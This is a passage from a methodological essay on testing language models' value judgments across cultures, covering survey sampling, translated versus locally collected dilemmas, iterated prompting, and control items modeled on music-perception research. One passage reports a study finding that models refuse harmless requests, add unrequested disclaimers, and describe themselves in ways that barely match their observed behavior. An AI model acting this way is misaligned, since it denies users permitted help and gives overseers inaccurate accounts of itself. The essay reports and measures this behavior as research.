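| World and European values surveys, 2017–2022 | 156,658 in 92 countries and territories | Face-to-face interviews with national samples | Widely spoken languages of each country | Meant to reflect the nation |
| PRISM, late 2023 | 1,500, born in 75 countries | Prolific, an online platform for paid studies | Almost entirely English | Skewed towards the educated |
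| Community Alignment, 2025 | 3,603 in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | A data-labeling platform | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi | Not balanced |
| YouGov survey for the same project | 15,000 in the same five countries | YouGov | The same five | Matched to the population |

The values surveys come closest to covering whole populations. Face-to-face interviewers can reach people who have never used a computer. Samples usually have at least 1,200 people per country, which is enough to estimate a national average but not the views of a small minority. There are about 19,000 Tsimane' among some 12 million Bolivians, so a representative sample of 1,200 would include about two of them, and the interviewers might not speak their language. A national average therefore can't show whether a judgment holds among the people most likely to be exceptions.

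PRISM is much less global than its 75 countries suggest. Those are countries of birth, so a person born in Lagos who now lives in London still adds Nigeria to the count. Agarwal and colleagues report that over 40% of participants came from the United States and Britain, which leaves an average of about a dozen for each of the other countries. In the group labeled "Middle East", 94% came from Israel. Participants had to use a laptop or desktop computer, which excluded people who go online only by phone. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample skews White, Western and educated. They matched only the American and British samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender.

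They also tested how much the choice of people matters. In a simulation, they let 100 Americans choose one of 21 models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and then looked at how other Americans had rated the chosen model. When all 100 were white, the average rating across the whole American sample was, if anything, higher than when the 100 were representative. But non-white Americans gave lower ratings to the models chosen by the all-white groups than to those chosen by the representative groups. A tester who reported only the overall average would have concluded that the all-white groups chose better.

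Community Alignment covers fewer countries in more depth, and 66% of its comparisons are in languages other than English. Zhang and colleagues also built a smaller set of 2,215 annotators, balanced on age, gender and ethnicity in all five countries but not on education. They avoid calling it representative. The YouGov survey matched education and region, so it is a better guide to what Indians or Brazilians in general prefer. Asking the annotators and the YouGov respondents the same questions would be an even better check, because it would show how far the annotators differ from their compatriots.

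A study that recruits the right people also needs to offer them answers that express different values. Zhang and colleagues gave everyday requests to 21 commercial and open models. On average, only 15% of the sets of four responses included one that leaned towards traditional values. An annotator who wanted such an answer could seldom pick one, so the dataset would record a preference for something else. When the researchers asked for four responses that "represent diverse values", the share rose to 60%. Community Alignment uses this method to produce the answers that annotators compare.

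Online platforms have too few participants in some countries to run a test there. Agarwal and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to reflect the values of India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, and wanted people in each country to judge the results. Prolific lacked enough participants in Malaysia and Zimbabwe, so the human test covered only the other three countries, with 176 evaluators. If other testers depend on the same platforms, their evidence will keep leaving out the same countries.

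The researchers could not get representative panels for the remaining countries either, so they asked evaluators which response was more typical of values commonly held in their country, rather than which one they preferred. This makes the evaluator's own opinion less important, but it means that an office worker in Mumbai, for example, has to guess what a farmer in Bihar thinks. Evaluators are then doing the prediction task described earlier, and their answers don't show that anyone would accept the advice.

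Agarwal and colleagues also scored the trained models automatically against country profiles from the GLOBE research program. Those profiles, published in 2004, come from about 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. Using a separate standard was sensible because the models could not score well just by repeating the survey they had learned from. But the GLOBE interviews date from the 1990s, so a model that moved towards the Zimbabwean profile moved towards the values Zimbabwean managers held about three decades ago.

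### Country and other social traits

Most tests of models compare them with countries, though a country's citizens also differ by income, schooling and religion. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) measured how much each of these matters in Europe, using answers from 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel to the 2023–2024 European Social Survey. They asked ten models and model settings the survey's value questions 20 times each, in English. The newest models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Medium 3.5.

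For each pairing of a person and a model, they calculated a score from 0 to 1 for how close the person's answers were to the model's most common ones. They then tried to predict the score from the person's country, from 15 social traits such as education, income, religion and age, and from both together.

Country alone explained between 7% (Mistral Large) and 28% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the variance. For every model, that was about as much as all 15 traits explained together, or more. Country and traits combined explained between 28% (DeepSeek V4) and 43% (Claude Opus 4.7), so more than half of the variance remained unexplained even after accounting for a person's country, income, religion and about a dozen other traits.

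The models matched Swedes best and Bulgarians worst, with a gap of 0.09 between their average scores. The differences between countries do not seem to come mainly from some having more of the kinds of people whom models match well, such as graduates. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents to give every country roughly the same mix of traits, the differences hardly shrank. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the country averages fell only from 0.0249 to 0.0241. The reweighting was imperfect, however, especially for religious denomination.

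The largest gap on any single trait was 0.05, between Protestants and Muslims. Comparing this with the gap between countries is not entirely fair, because the highest and lowest of 30 countries tend to be farther apart than the highest and lowest of a few denominations, even if country and religion matter equally. The shares of variance are a better guide to which matters more.

Unlike the rhythm study, these results are direct evidence about values. People with more education and more comfortable incomes tended to match the models better, so a tester who recruits mostly graduates will probably make a model look closer to a country's values than it is. The people who used the internet most and those who used it least both matched the models better than average, so hours online would have been a poor measure of exposure to whatever shaped the models.

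The importance of country also depends on what counts as a value. The full set of questions covered topics such as trust in the European Parliament and adoption by same-sex couples, and national politics and media may strongly influence the answers. Wightman and colleagues repeated the analysis with 21 questions that describe a fictional person and ask how much the respondent resembles them. For the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, country explained much less than before, both in absolute terms and relative to the social traits. Country remained far ahead of the social traits only for Claude Opus 4.6. A test of advice about marriage might fall anywhere between these results, so its designers should record both country and social traits.

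Country may matter more outside Europe, where the differences between countries can be larger. Agarwal and colleagues used the survey answers of 500 people from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe to predict where each lived. A simple statistical model was right 89% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. People within each country may still differ widely, because small differences between countries on many questions can add up to a recognizable pattern even if answers to each question overlap heavily.

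### A procedure for choosing groups

Testers should start with the trait the judgment is likely to depend on. For the arranged marriage, that could be how people usually find a spouse and how much they rely on relatives afterwards. Twelve countries where nearly everyone chooses their own spouse would add little to a test that already included Boston. Four groups who marry in different ways would be better, even if two of them live in the same country.

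Jacoby and colleagues deliberately looked for groups with unusual rhythmic traditions, because a uniform sample of the world would probably have contained mostly listeners with fairly Western habits. It would also have needed many more groups to reveal the same diversity. Deliberate selection is a good way to find exceptions, so it suits testing a claim that every group accepts some piece of advice, but it can't show what share of humanity accepts that advice. To test a claim about "60% of adults in each country", testers need national samples as well.

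Researchers should then choose at least two groups per country with different exposure to global culture. In Nigeria, these could be students in Lagos and farmers in a village a few hours away, all of them Yoruba speakers so that both groups can answer in the same language. In the United States, they could be students in Boston and Hasidic families in Brooklyn, many of whom use matchmakers and avoid much of popular culture. If only the two student groups accept the model's advice, their agreement is weak evidence of what Nigerians and Americans in general would accept.

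A difference between students and farmers could still come from age, income or schooling. Comparing only people of similar age, as the rhythm study did, would control for age. Adding a third group, such as young market traders in Lagos who never went to university, would help show whether schooling explains the difference. The groups also need to be larger than those in the rhythm study, which had between 12 and 65 people each, because each person will supply less data. People tested face to face in that study supplied about 22 end points each on average, but a person usually has only one opinion on a question such as whether to call off a wedding.

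Finally, testers should record each person's exposure rather than infer it from the group's label. The rhythm researchers asked about languages, education, musical experience and favorite artists. For value judgments, testers could ask about schooling, languages, time spent abroad or in a large city, foreign films and social media, and use of chatbots. Chatbot use matters because someone who regularly asks ChatGPT for advice may already have picked up some of the views in its answers. A national index of global integration is too coarse because the dancers in Sagele and the students in Bamako would get the same score.

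## Writing the questions and choosing the form of answer

A tester in Boston might ask whether the user facing an arranged marriage should "follow their heart" or "obey their parents". A respondent in Lagos would have to pick one, even if people there discuss such decisions in other terms. The rhythm study mostly avoided this problem because tapping needs few words, but a test of value judgments consists almost entirely of words.

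Research on the mood of songs has the same difficulty. Software that recognizes mood learns from songs that people have labeled, mostly in English. *GlobalMood* (Lee, Çelen and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used collection from 2007 that sorted Western songs into five groups with labels such as "wistful". American undergraduates labeled another collection with 18 English mood words. In 2014, researchers who wanted to compare Korean and American listeners translated the 2007 labels into Korean. This made the listeners' answers easy to compare, but the Koreans could not report a mood that was missing from the American list.

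### Letting listeners choose the words

Lee's team let listeners supply the words instead. They took YouTube's weekly charts for 59 countries from 2017 to 2023, dropped every song that had charted in more than one country, and drew 20 songs per country, 1,180 in all. Then 778 people in the United States, France, Mexico, South Korea and Egypt produced mood words in their own languages for about 200 of the songs. They worked in chains:

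1. The first participant hears a 15-second excerpt and types single words for its mood.
2. The next participant, from the same country, hears the same excerpt and rates how well each word fits. This person can also add words and flag any that do not describe a mood.
3. The chain continues through ten participants.
4. The researchers drop words that more than two people in a chain flagged. They score the rest by multiplying how often a word came up by its average rating.

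The number of different words the chains produced ranged from 283 in Arabic to 870 in Spanish. The Korean top 20 included a word for appealing or pleading that was missing from the other four lists. A weakness of the method, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the first people in a chain can influence everyone after them.

Another 1,741 people then rated all 1,180 songs on the top 20 words in their language. They gave 988,925 ratings, or about eight for each pairing of a song and a word. Because everyone heard the same songs, researchers can use the ratings to match words across languages. If an Arabic word and a French word score high on the same songs and low on the same songs, listeners use them in much the same way.

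Six words had direct equivalents in at least four of the languages. The table shows how strongly the ratings correlated between countries, and how strongly two halves of the raters within one country agreed.

| Word | Between countries | Within a country |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Fun | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Love | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Sad | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Rhythmic | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Happy | 0.37 | 0.45 |

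For most of these words, people in different countries agreed about as well as people in the same country. Lee and colleagues emphasize the gap for "happy", which many psychologists consider a basic human emotion, but the evidence about that word is weak because the uncertainty ranges for its two figures overlap heavily (0.28 to 0.45 and 0.24 to 0.59).

An earlier study by the same group, *Are Expressions for Music Emotions the Same Across Cultures?* (Celen, van Rijn and colleagues, 2025), found much larger mismatches using a similar procedure with 672 people in Brazil, the United States and South Korea. The Korean word for "passionate" barely correlated with the English one (0.05), although raters within each country agreed fairly well on what their own word meant. The Portuguese "emocionante" and its supposed equivalent "exciting" had a correlation of -0.50, so Brazilians tended to use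 their word for songs that Americans found unexciting, perhaps because "emocionante" can also mean "moving". Researchers who relied on the dictionary translation would have concluded that Brazilians and Americans hear the same songs in opposite ways.

The broad structure was more alike than the individual words. Lee's team mapped all 100 words by how listeners had used them. One region held energetic, pleasant words such as "lively", and the other held calmer words, from "peaceful" to "sad". Psychologists describe these differences as arousal (how energetic a feeling is) and valence (how pleasant it is). Moral language could follow a similar pattern, with people agreeing widely that an act is bad but less on whether it is disrespectful, selfish or unfair.

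The researchers also tested models that take sound as well as text. Google's Gemini rated the songs in all five languages. Its average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.34 for version 1.5 Flash to 0.50 for 2.5 Pro, the newest version in this 2025 study. The correlation between two halves of the human raters was about the same as 2.5 Pro's. CLAP, an open model that scores how well a text fits a sound, started at 0.08. After further training on 1,000 of the songs, it reached 0.31 on the other 180. The gain was largest for Arabic, from 0.11 to 0.46.

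As a control, the team trained another copy of CLAP on text in which a language model had translated all the non-English words into English. This copy reached only 0.13. Lee and colleagues conclude that the local words carried cultural information that was lost in translation. This is plausible, but the ranges for the two results overlap, and the control copy could not learn any Arabic or Korean vocabulary.

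### Translating dilemmas or collecting them

Comparing moral questions to mood words is an analogy, but testers face a similar choice with both. They can write a dilemma in English and translate it, or ask people in each place which dilemmas they face and how they talk about them.

A chain like the one for songs could work for dilemmas. An adult in Lagos describes a family decision they wanted advice on. The next person rates how common and how difficult it is, flags it if it isn't a moral question, and adds a dilemma of their own. The chain might show that people worry less about missing feelings than about a quarrel between the two families or the cost of the wedding. It could also reveal moral terms with no English equivalent. Yoruba speakers, for instance, call a person of good character an *ọmọlúàbí*, a word that combines honesty, respect for others and hard work, which a translated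 list of English virtues would separate.

With translated dilemmas, everyone judges roughly the same situation, but it may be rare or odd in some places. Local dilemmas are more relevant, but if a model does worse on the ones from Lagos, the reason may be that they are harder. Music researchers could avoid this trade-off because songs, unlike dilemmas, need no translation. A reasonable compromise is to collect dilemmas in every place and translate each one for all the others, so that people in Boston also judge the ones from Lagos.

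### The same models in six languages

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025; revised in 2026 with newer models) used both translated and local questions. It tested 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models had 2 billion to 70 billion parameters and included versions of Llama 3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, so the results do not cover the largest commercial systems.

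Two sets of questions were written in English. One has 148 cases about when people may break a rule, and the other, called ETHICS, has more than 130,000 items on subjects such as duty and fairness. A third set came from China. The researchers translated these three into the other languages with software. They also used 194 dilemmas per language from a fourth set, UniMoral, which needed no translation because people had written and judged its dilemmas separately in each language.

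The score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a model's verdicts matched the human ones on every item. On the English questions, the models did best in English, as one might expect. On the Chinese questions they did best in Russian (0.51), with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind. On the local dilemmas, English was again well ahead:

| Language | Score on local dilemmas |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
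| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

Farid's team argues that translation cannot be the main reason for the English advantage, since the advantage persists even when nothing was translated. The argument is good, but it does not show that the models hold the values of English speakers, because the six sets contain different dilemmas. The Hindi dilemmas may be harder, or the people who judged them may have disagreed.

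The Hindi score also looks too low to be explained by values. If each of two possible actions is the majority's choice about half the time, choosing at random scores about 0.5, and always picking the same action scores about 0.33. The answers of a model that scores 0.32 may therefore not depend on the dilemmas at all. Control items in Hindi, with answers that should be the same everywhere, would help show whether the models understood the task.

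Farid and colleagues also used Llama 3.3 70B to label the ethical theories in the explanations that Qwen3.5 27B, the best scorer, gave for its verdicts. Utilitarianism, which judges an act by its effects on well-being, was the most common theory in every language except Hindi, where reasoning from duty was most common. The researchers conclude that changing the language changes a model's verdicts more than its underlying moral ideas, which lean Western.

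The instructions may have contributed to this similarity, because some of them specified, in all six languages, which kind of ethics the model should apply. The human check on the labels was also limited, with one expert reviewing 40 explanations, all in English or Hindi.

The team measured moral vocabulary with an English dictionary that links words to values such as care and authority. They translated it with software, which is the weakness GlobalMood was designed to avoid. In the translated scenarios, words about care made a verdict of "permissible" more likely in four of the six languages. For the local dilemmas, the researchers instead used annotators' answers to a questionnaire about values, and the importance of care did not predict the models' choices in any of the languages. The difference might be due to translation, the change of measure, or the much smaller number of local dilemmas.

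Finally, they searched the public training text of OLMo 2 32B for phrases from the model's answers. Only about 3% of the words in its English answers matched the training text exactly, and the share was similarly low in other languages. Most of the matching web pages were in the same language as the answer. The model therefore doesn't seem to copy its moral reasoning from a few English pages, although matching phrases can't show which pages shaped a judgment.

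### What a shift between languages means

Translated questionnaires also produce different scores in different languages. *AIPsychoBench* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 777 questions from psychological tests in eight languages. Software translated the questions, and two researchers checked a sample. On 43 of the tests' 112 subscales, the scores in other languages differed from the English ones by between 5% and 20.2% of the maximum.

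The largest shift was in Arabic, on a subscale about how much a person's self-worth depends on God's love. In Japanese and Chinese, the models scored about 9% higher on one measure of perfectionism. Most of these tests measure personality rather than value judgments, but a similar shift in moral advice would mean the model fails on consistency.

A shift like this could have several causes. The translation may have changed the question, the model may understand one language less well, or it may associate a language with the views of its speakers. The last is especially likely here because Xie and colleagues told the models to answer as a person taking a psychological test. A model answering as an Arabic-speaking test taker is closer to predicting what Arabic speakers would say than to giving its own judgment.

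Testers can check the translation by giving both versions of a question to bilingual people. If their answers shift in the same way as the model's, the wording is probably responsible. But some bilingual people may answer differently in each language even when the translation is good.

### Five forms of answer

The form of the answer matters as much as the wording of the question. The arranged marriage could appear in a test in at least five forms:

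| Form | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | "How acceptable is it to refuse, from 1 to 5?" | Shows degrees of approval | People and models may use the scale differently |
| Forced choice | "Should the user accept or refuse?" | Easy to score and compare | Leaves out compromises, such as a longer engagement |
| Free advice | The user's story, followed by "What should I do?" | Closest to ordinary use | Someone has to decide what the answer recommends |
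| Action in a task | "Write my reply to my aunt, who wants a date for the wedding" | Can reveal a judgment that the model does not state | The reply may reflect the user's wishes instead |
| Iterated prompting | Each answer becomes part of the next question | Makes small leanings visible | The procedure itself may produce the result |

Most comparisons with survey data use ratings and forced choices because surveys ask people for answers in those forms. These forms are most useful if a model that calls refusal "acceptable" also tells real users that they may refuse, but evidence from outside morality suggests that testers should not assume it does.

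Earlier researchers had given models human personality tests and found that the answers did not predict behavior. One possible explanation was that human traits were the wrong categories for a machine, much as English mood words may be wrong for Korean listeners. Contreras (2026) avoided this problem in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 questions about things models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. The 25 models came from 17 developers and included Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, and each answered every question 30 times.

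The models' answers were very stable and fell into five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Contreras then gave each model 20 ordinary requests, five times each, and had 151 people rate a sample of the responses on the same traits.

The correlation between how the models described themselves and how people rated them averaged 0.09, with a range of -0.07 to 0.18. The human ratings were noisy, but reliable enough to have shown correlations of 0.55 or more. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, though even this could be chance. Guardedness, the trait that people rated most reliably, had a correlation of -0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

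Of the 300 questions, 240 asked for a rating and 60 offered a choice between four responses to a scenario. The models' rankings on the two forms were unrelated (an average correlation of -0.07), even when the questions were about the same tendency. Ranking models by their ratings may therefore be little help in predicting how they would rank on forced choices.

These traits are habits of style, and all the raters came from English-speaking countries, so the study doesn't show that moral ratings fail to predict moral advice. It does show that an answer can be perfectly repeatable and still predict almost nothing about behavior, so testers who want to make claims about advice should collect examples of it.

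Someone then has to score the answers. Testers often use another language model because it is cheap. But Contreras found that, on responsiveness, the models' descriptions of themselves had a correlation of 0.53 with the ratings of three judge models and only 0.18 with people's ratings. The difference was barely significant and was one of several that Contreras could have tested. Still, models may share an idea of good behavior that people do not. For the arranged marriage question, people from both Lagos and Boston should score at least a sample of the advice.

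### Iterated prompting

Iterated prompting adapts the method of the rhythm study to language models. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used it on GPT-4 with questions such as how long a man will live:

1. The computer picks a random age, say 62.
2. It tells the model that a man is 62 and asks what age he will reach. The model might answer 81.
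3. The computer picks a new age at random between 1 and 81, say 34, and asks again.
4. After 12 rounds, it keeps the last prediction.
5. It runs 100 such chains and plots the last predictions.

Let p(h) be the model's prior for a lifespan h, and p(d|h) the chance of meeting a man at age d if his lifespan is h. Given an age d, a model that follows Bayes' rule assigns each lifespan a probability proportional to p(d|h) × p(h). If the model draws its answers from these probabilities, and the computer draws each new age from the same p(d|h), the answers in the chain eventually follow the prior, as with the tapped rhythms.

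GPT-4's end points were similar to people's for lifespans, film running times and several other quantities. They were more accurate than people's for the lengths of pharaohs' reigns, which people tend to overestimate.

For judgments about cause and effect, Zhu and Griffiths also checked whether the recovered prior could predict new answers from GPT-4. The prior's predictions correlated with GPT-4's answers at 0.86 for causes that produce an effect and 0.79 for causes that prevent one. The correlations were 0.85 and 0.72 for a prior that treated every strength of cause as equally likely, so the prior recovered from the chains improved the predictions only a little.

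When GPT-4 predicted the next hundred coin flips from the outcome of ten, its chains drifted towards coins that always land heads or always land tails. Human chains drift similarly, but it would be strange for a model to expect such coins.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer a simpler explanation. Suppose the model has no expectations about coins and just repeats the proportion it sees. After 6 heads in 10 flips, it predicts 60 in 100. The computer then simulates ten flips of a coin with a 60% chance of heads and might get 7, so the model predicts 70. The number of heads in ten flips changes randomly from round to round until it reaches 0 or 10, where it stays, because a coin with no chance of heads never produces one and a coin certain to land heads always does. The average over many chains doesn't change, so a chain that starts with 3 heads has a 30%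 chance of ending at all heads. The end points then seem to show a belief in extreme coins that the model doesn't have.

Their test starts the chains from different values. If the end points reflect a prior, the start should not matter. GPT-4o mini failed this test, and its end points closely followed the formula for a model that only repeats proportions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B passed. The chains for both Claude models settled around the value for a fair coin. All six models in the study passed on life expectancy.

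GPT-4o's results show why passing isn't enough. Its chains ended at all heads wherever they started, apparently because the model avoided predicting zero heads, which left all heads as the only place a chain could get stuck. Cui and Yu do not think this reflected a belief that coins always land heads.

The end point can also depend on the instructions. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed 20 texts through chains of 50 steps, using six models including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B. They told the models to rephrase each text, take inspiration from it or continue it. Their method does not assume that a model has a prior. They fitted a line that predicts a text's score at the end of a chain from its score at the start:

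end = a + b × start

If b lies between -1 and 1, further chains would settle at a/(1 - b), which the researchers call an attractor. Its strength is 1 - |b|, so a strong attractor nearly erases the effect of the starting text. Attractors were strongest when the models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. The two freer instructions also led to more positive texts, so the end point depends on the instructions as well as the model.

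### When an end point counts as a bias

Moral questions raise a further problem because p(d|h) has no obvious meaning for them. A lifespan makes some current ages possible and others impossible, so the computer can use it to choose the next age. But the judgment that a man should support his parents does not make any particular observation more likely. A tester could ask how many of 100 neighbors would approve and then simulate neighbors, but that measures the model's prediction of other people's views. Passing advice along a chain is closer to the telephone game.

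Suppose a tester tells a model that a man in Lagos sends 40% of his salary to his parents, and asks what share his younger brother should send from a similar job. The tester then uses the model's answer as the share in the next question, about another family. If the model always answers with 3 percentage points plus 0.7 times the share it has just read, its answers will be 31%, 24.7%, 20.3% and so on, approaching 3/(1 - 0.7), or 10%. A tester who asked only the first question would have thought the model favored 31%, when that answer came mostly from the 40% the tester happened to mention.

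The tester can count 10% as the model's bias only if chains starting at 0% and at 80% also end there. The result should also hold when the tester changes the instructions or the rule that turns each answer into the next question. Most importantly, the model should also give advice close to 10% outside the chain, when new users ask how much to send home without mentioning a figure. Users normally see the first answer rather than the fiftieth, so a chain can show the direction of a bias but exaggerate its practical effect.

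The tester can call the end point a prior only if two further conditions hold. The model must draw its answers in proportion to their probability instead of always giving the most likely one, and the computer's rule for choosing the next question must match what the model assumes. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a proof that repeated learning amplifies prior biases if models approximate Bayesian reasoning when they learn from a prompt. It also cites evidence that the general pattern holds for learners that do not reason this way, but that evidence wouldn't justify treating the end points as exact measures of prior probabilities.

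Each chain should stay in one language, because repeated translation could change who wronged whom in a moral dilemma. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), a study of repeated machine translation, gives an example of a similar change in a story. At the tenth step, a bus received a $50,000 fine after a rock fell from it. By the hundredth, a small car received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it.

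*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, 2026) describes a newer method that does not use chains. The researchers read the probabilities that three small models, two from the Gemma 3 family and one Llama 3.2, assigned to each possible answer. The questions contained no evidence for any answer, so whatever the models favored had to come from the models or the wording. The researchers then estimated the single distribution that best fitted all the questions on a topic. The method does not assume that the model reasons by Bayes' rule, but it needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial developers do not provide.

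The main test used questions about social stereotypes, where the right answer was always that nobody could know. Gemma 3 4B had similar scores for disability and religion on the usual measure of bias. Yet on disability it rarely gave the right answer, and its wrong answers went both with and against the stereotype. On religion it mostly gave the right answer, but its wrong answers tended to follow the stereotype.

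An average score for advice on the arranged marriage could hide the same difference. One model might nearly always leave the decision to the user and advise refusing in the few remaining cases. Another might tell slightly more than half of its users to refuse and the rest to accept. Both would have average scores slightly towards refusal, but the second would be giving firm and contradictory advice to people in the same situation.

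## Checking that answers reflect values and not the test

If a model gives the same rating to accepting the arranged marriage and to refusing it, the model may treat both choices as reasonable, may have misunderstood the question, or may give nearly everything a middling rating. Music researchers faced the same ambiguity when villagers in the Amazon gave equal ratings to chords Westerners like and chords Westerners dislike.

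### Chords in the Amazon

Musicians call combinations of notes consonant if they sound agreeable and dissonant if they grate. To most Western listeners, C with G is consonant and C with F sharp is dissonant. Scientists have long disagreed about whether the preference for consonance is innate or comes from hearing Western music, which almost everyone alive has heard.

*Why we like the music we do* (2016), a press release from MIT, describes an attempt to settle the question by the neuroscientist Josh McDermott, the anthropologist Ricardo Godoy and two colleagues. They compared five groups with different exposure to Western music:

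| Group | People | Background | Preference for consonance |
|---|---|---|---|
| American musicians | 23 | At least two years of playing an instrument | Strongest |
| American non-musicians | 25 | At most one year | Strong |
| Residents of La Paz | 24 | Bolivia's capital | Modest |
| Residents of San Borja | 26 | A small town in the Bolivian Amazon | Modest |
| Tsimane' villagers | 64 | No electricity; reachable only by canoe | None detectable |

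The Tsimane' were especially useful because their music has no harmony. They sing and play one at a time, and pairs of musicians could not coordinate when the researchers asked them to perform together.

Listeners wore headphones and heard one chord at a time, made of either synthetic notes or a singer's voice. The consonant chords were the major third, perfect fourth, perfect fifth and major triad. The dissonant ones were the minor second, major second, tritone, major seventh and augmented triad. After each chord, listeners said whether they liked it a lot, liked it a little, disliked it a little or disliked it a lot. The experimenter could not hear the chord, so could not steer the answer.

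The Tsimane' gave consonant and dissonant chords similar ratings. This would be weak evidence by itself, because people who misunderstood the task or answered at random would produce the same result. The researchers therefore checked several other explanations.

All five groups preferred recordings of laughter to recordings of gasps, by about the same amount, so the Tsimane' understood the scale. All five also preferred smooth tones to rough ones. The researchers made the smooth tones by playing two close pitches to different ears, which removed their roughness. Among Americans, the preference for smooth tones was the smallest the team measured, so the test could detect weak preferences as well as strong ones.

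In 2015, the team tested 50 Tsimane' from other villages, none of whom owned a radio. They could usually hear when the components of a tone were out of tune with each other, but even those who were best at this did not prefer consonant chords. The researchers also built harmonies from recordings of Tsimane' songs, in case the earlier chords had been too strange. American listeners preferred the consonant versions but the Tsimane' did not, although they consistently liked some songs better than others.

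### Objections and later results

*The Nature and Nurture of Musical Consonance* (Bowling, Hoeschele and colleagues, 2017) rejected the conclusion that biology plays little part in the preference for consonance. A music researcher's blog post, *Is the Perception of Consonance and Dissonance Universal?* (2019), lists the paper's main criticisms of the experiment.

One objection is that the team never tested the octave, the most consonant interval. Another is that the Tsimane' did prefer the perfect fifth to the minor second, which appeared only in the supplementary figures. But Tsimane' ratings rose with the distance between the two notes (a correlation of 0.94 for synthetic notes in the second study), so they may have preferred the fifth because it is much wider than the minor second. They did not prefer it to the major seventh, which is dissonant but wider still. A high rating for the octave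 would have been just as hard to interpret, because the octave is wider than all of these intervals.

Bowling and colleagues also argued that cultures use a four-step liking scale differently. This worry is reasonable, but the results for laughter and rough tones largely resolve it. Finally, they pointed out that Tsimane' songs use five-note scales with many consonant intervals. But the Tsimane' sing those notes one after another, so the scales are better evidence about melody than about chords.

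According to the blog post, the augmented triad is a poor example of dissonance because it is not very rough and Westerners may dislike it only because they know Western keys. This weakens the results for three-note chords but not those for two-note chords, which included the minor second, the harshest interval in Western music.

*Music perception: No strong evidence to reject innate biases* raises a more serious objection. It argues that five populations are too few to support strong conclusions about causes, and that an innate bias need not appear in everyone. The experiment shows that people can lack the preference, which refutes an absolute universal but does not rule out a biological contribution. *This sounds important*, a study of newborns, found that their brains already process consonant sounds differently, though they might have learned this in the womb.

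The Tsimane' result itself has held up. *Perceptual fusion of musical notes by native Amazonians suggests universal representations of musical intervals* reports a new experiment with 31 Tsimane' and 28 Americans. The Americans' preference for consonance had an effect size of 1.21 for synthetic notes and 0.65 for sung ones. For the Tsimane', the figures were 0.10 and 0.02, and changing the tuning system made no difference. Yet the two groups were similar in which pairs of notes they tended to hear as a single sound, so they seem to share the perception but not the preference. (McPherson et al. (2025) went on to study Tsimane' with more outside contact.)

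### Control items for a model

Laughter and gasps served as control items, questions whose answer the researchers expected to be the same in every group. By analogy, a test of a language model could include a check for each doubt that the music researchers had to rule out:

| Doubt | Check in the music study | Check for the arranged marriage test |
|---|---|---|
| Does the respondent understand the scale? | Laughter and gasps | Rate helping a lost child and robbing one |
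| Can the test detect a weak preference? | Smooth and rough tones | Rate forgetting a friend's birthday, and forgetting it and then lying about it |
| Does the respondent notice the difference? | Judging whether a tone is in tune | Ask who proposed the match and how the user feels |
| Is the material too foreign? | Harmonies made from Tsimane' songs | Use dilemmas that people in Lagos wrote |

Testers should run the controls in every language, as suggested earlier for Hindi, and with every stated culture. Easy controls are not enough, because a model may recognize from a single word that robbery is wrong but lose track of who wants what in a long story about two families.

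Responses to a control item can also vary by culture. The Balkan singers seek out roughness, for example, and *Automatic Responses to Rough Intervals* (Armitage et al.) mentions others in the Baltic region and Papua New Guinea who do the same. If McDermott's team had tested those singers, the roughness control might have failed even though everyone understood the task. Testers therefore need to try their moral controls on people from each group before using them on a model.

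### Response bias

A respondent can pass the controls and still lean towards one end of the scale. Psychologists detect this with reversed items. An anxious person agrees with "I worry about things" and disagrees with "I keep my cool", while someone who agrees with everything agrees with both.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this idea to 56 models. Ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, which they tested in April and May 2026. The models completed a personality questionnaire of 300 statements and 24 scales and tasks about risk. The researchers assumed that each answer has this form:

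answer = m + k(θ - m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's real position and b is the response bias. The value of k is 1 for an ordinary item and -1 for a reversed one. If F is the average answer to the ordinary items and R the average answer to the reversed ones, then:

θ = m + (F - R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 - m

A model might be asked to rate two statements from 1 to 5, where 5 means "strongly agree": "A daughter should accept the husband her parents choose" and "A daughter should refuse a husband she did not choose". If it answers 4 to both, its position is 3, the midpoint, and its bias towards agreeing is 1. A tester who used only the first statement would conclude that the model sides with the parents.

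Reversing a moral statement is harder than reversing a statement about worry. If the second statement were "A daughter may refuse", a person could sensibly agree with both, believing that she should accept but has the right to refuse. Testers can check their pairs by giving them to people and seeing whether those who agree with one statement tend to disagree with the other.

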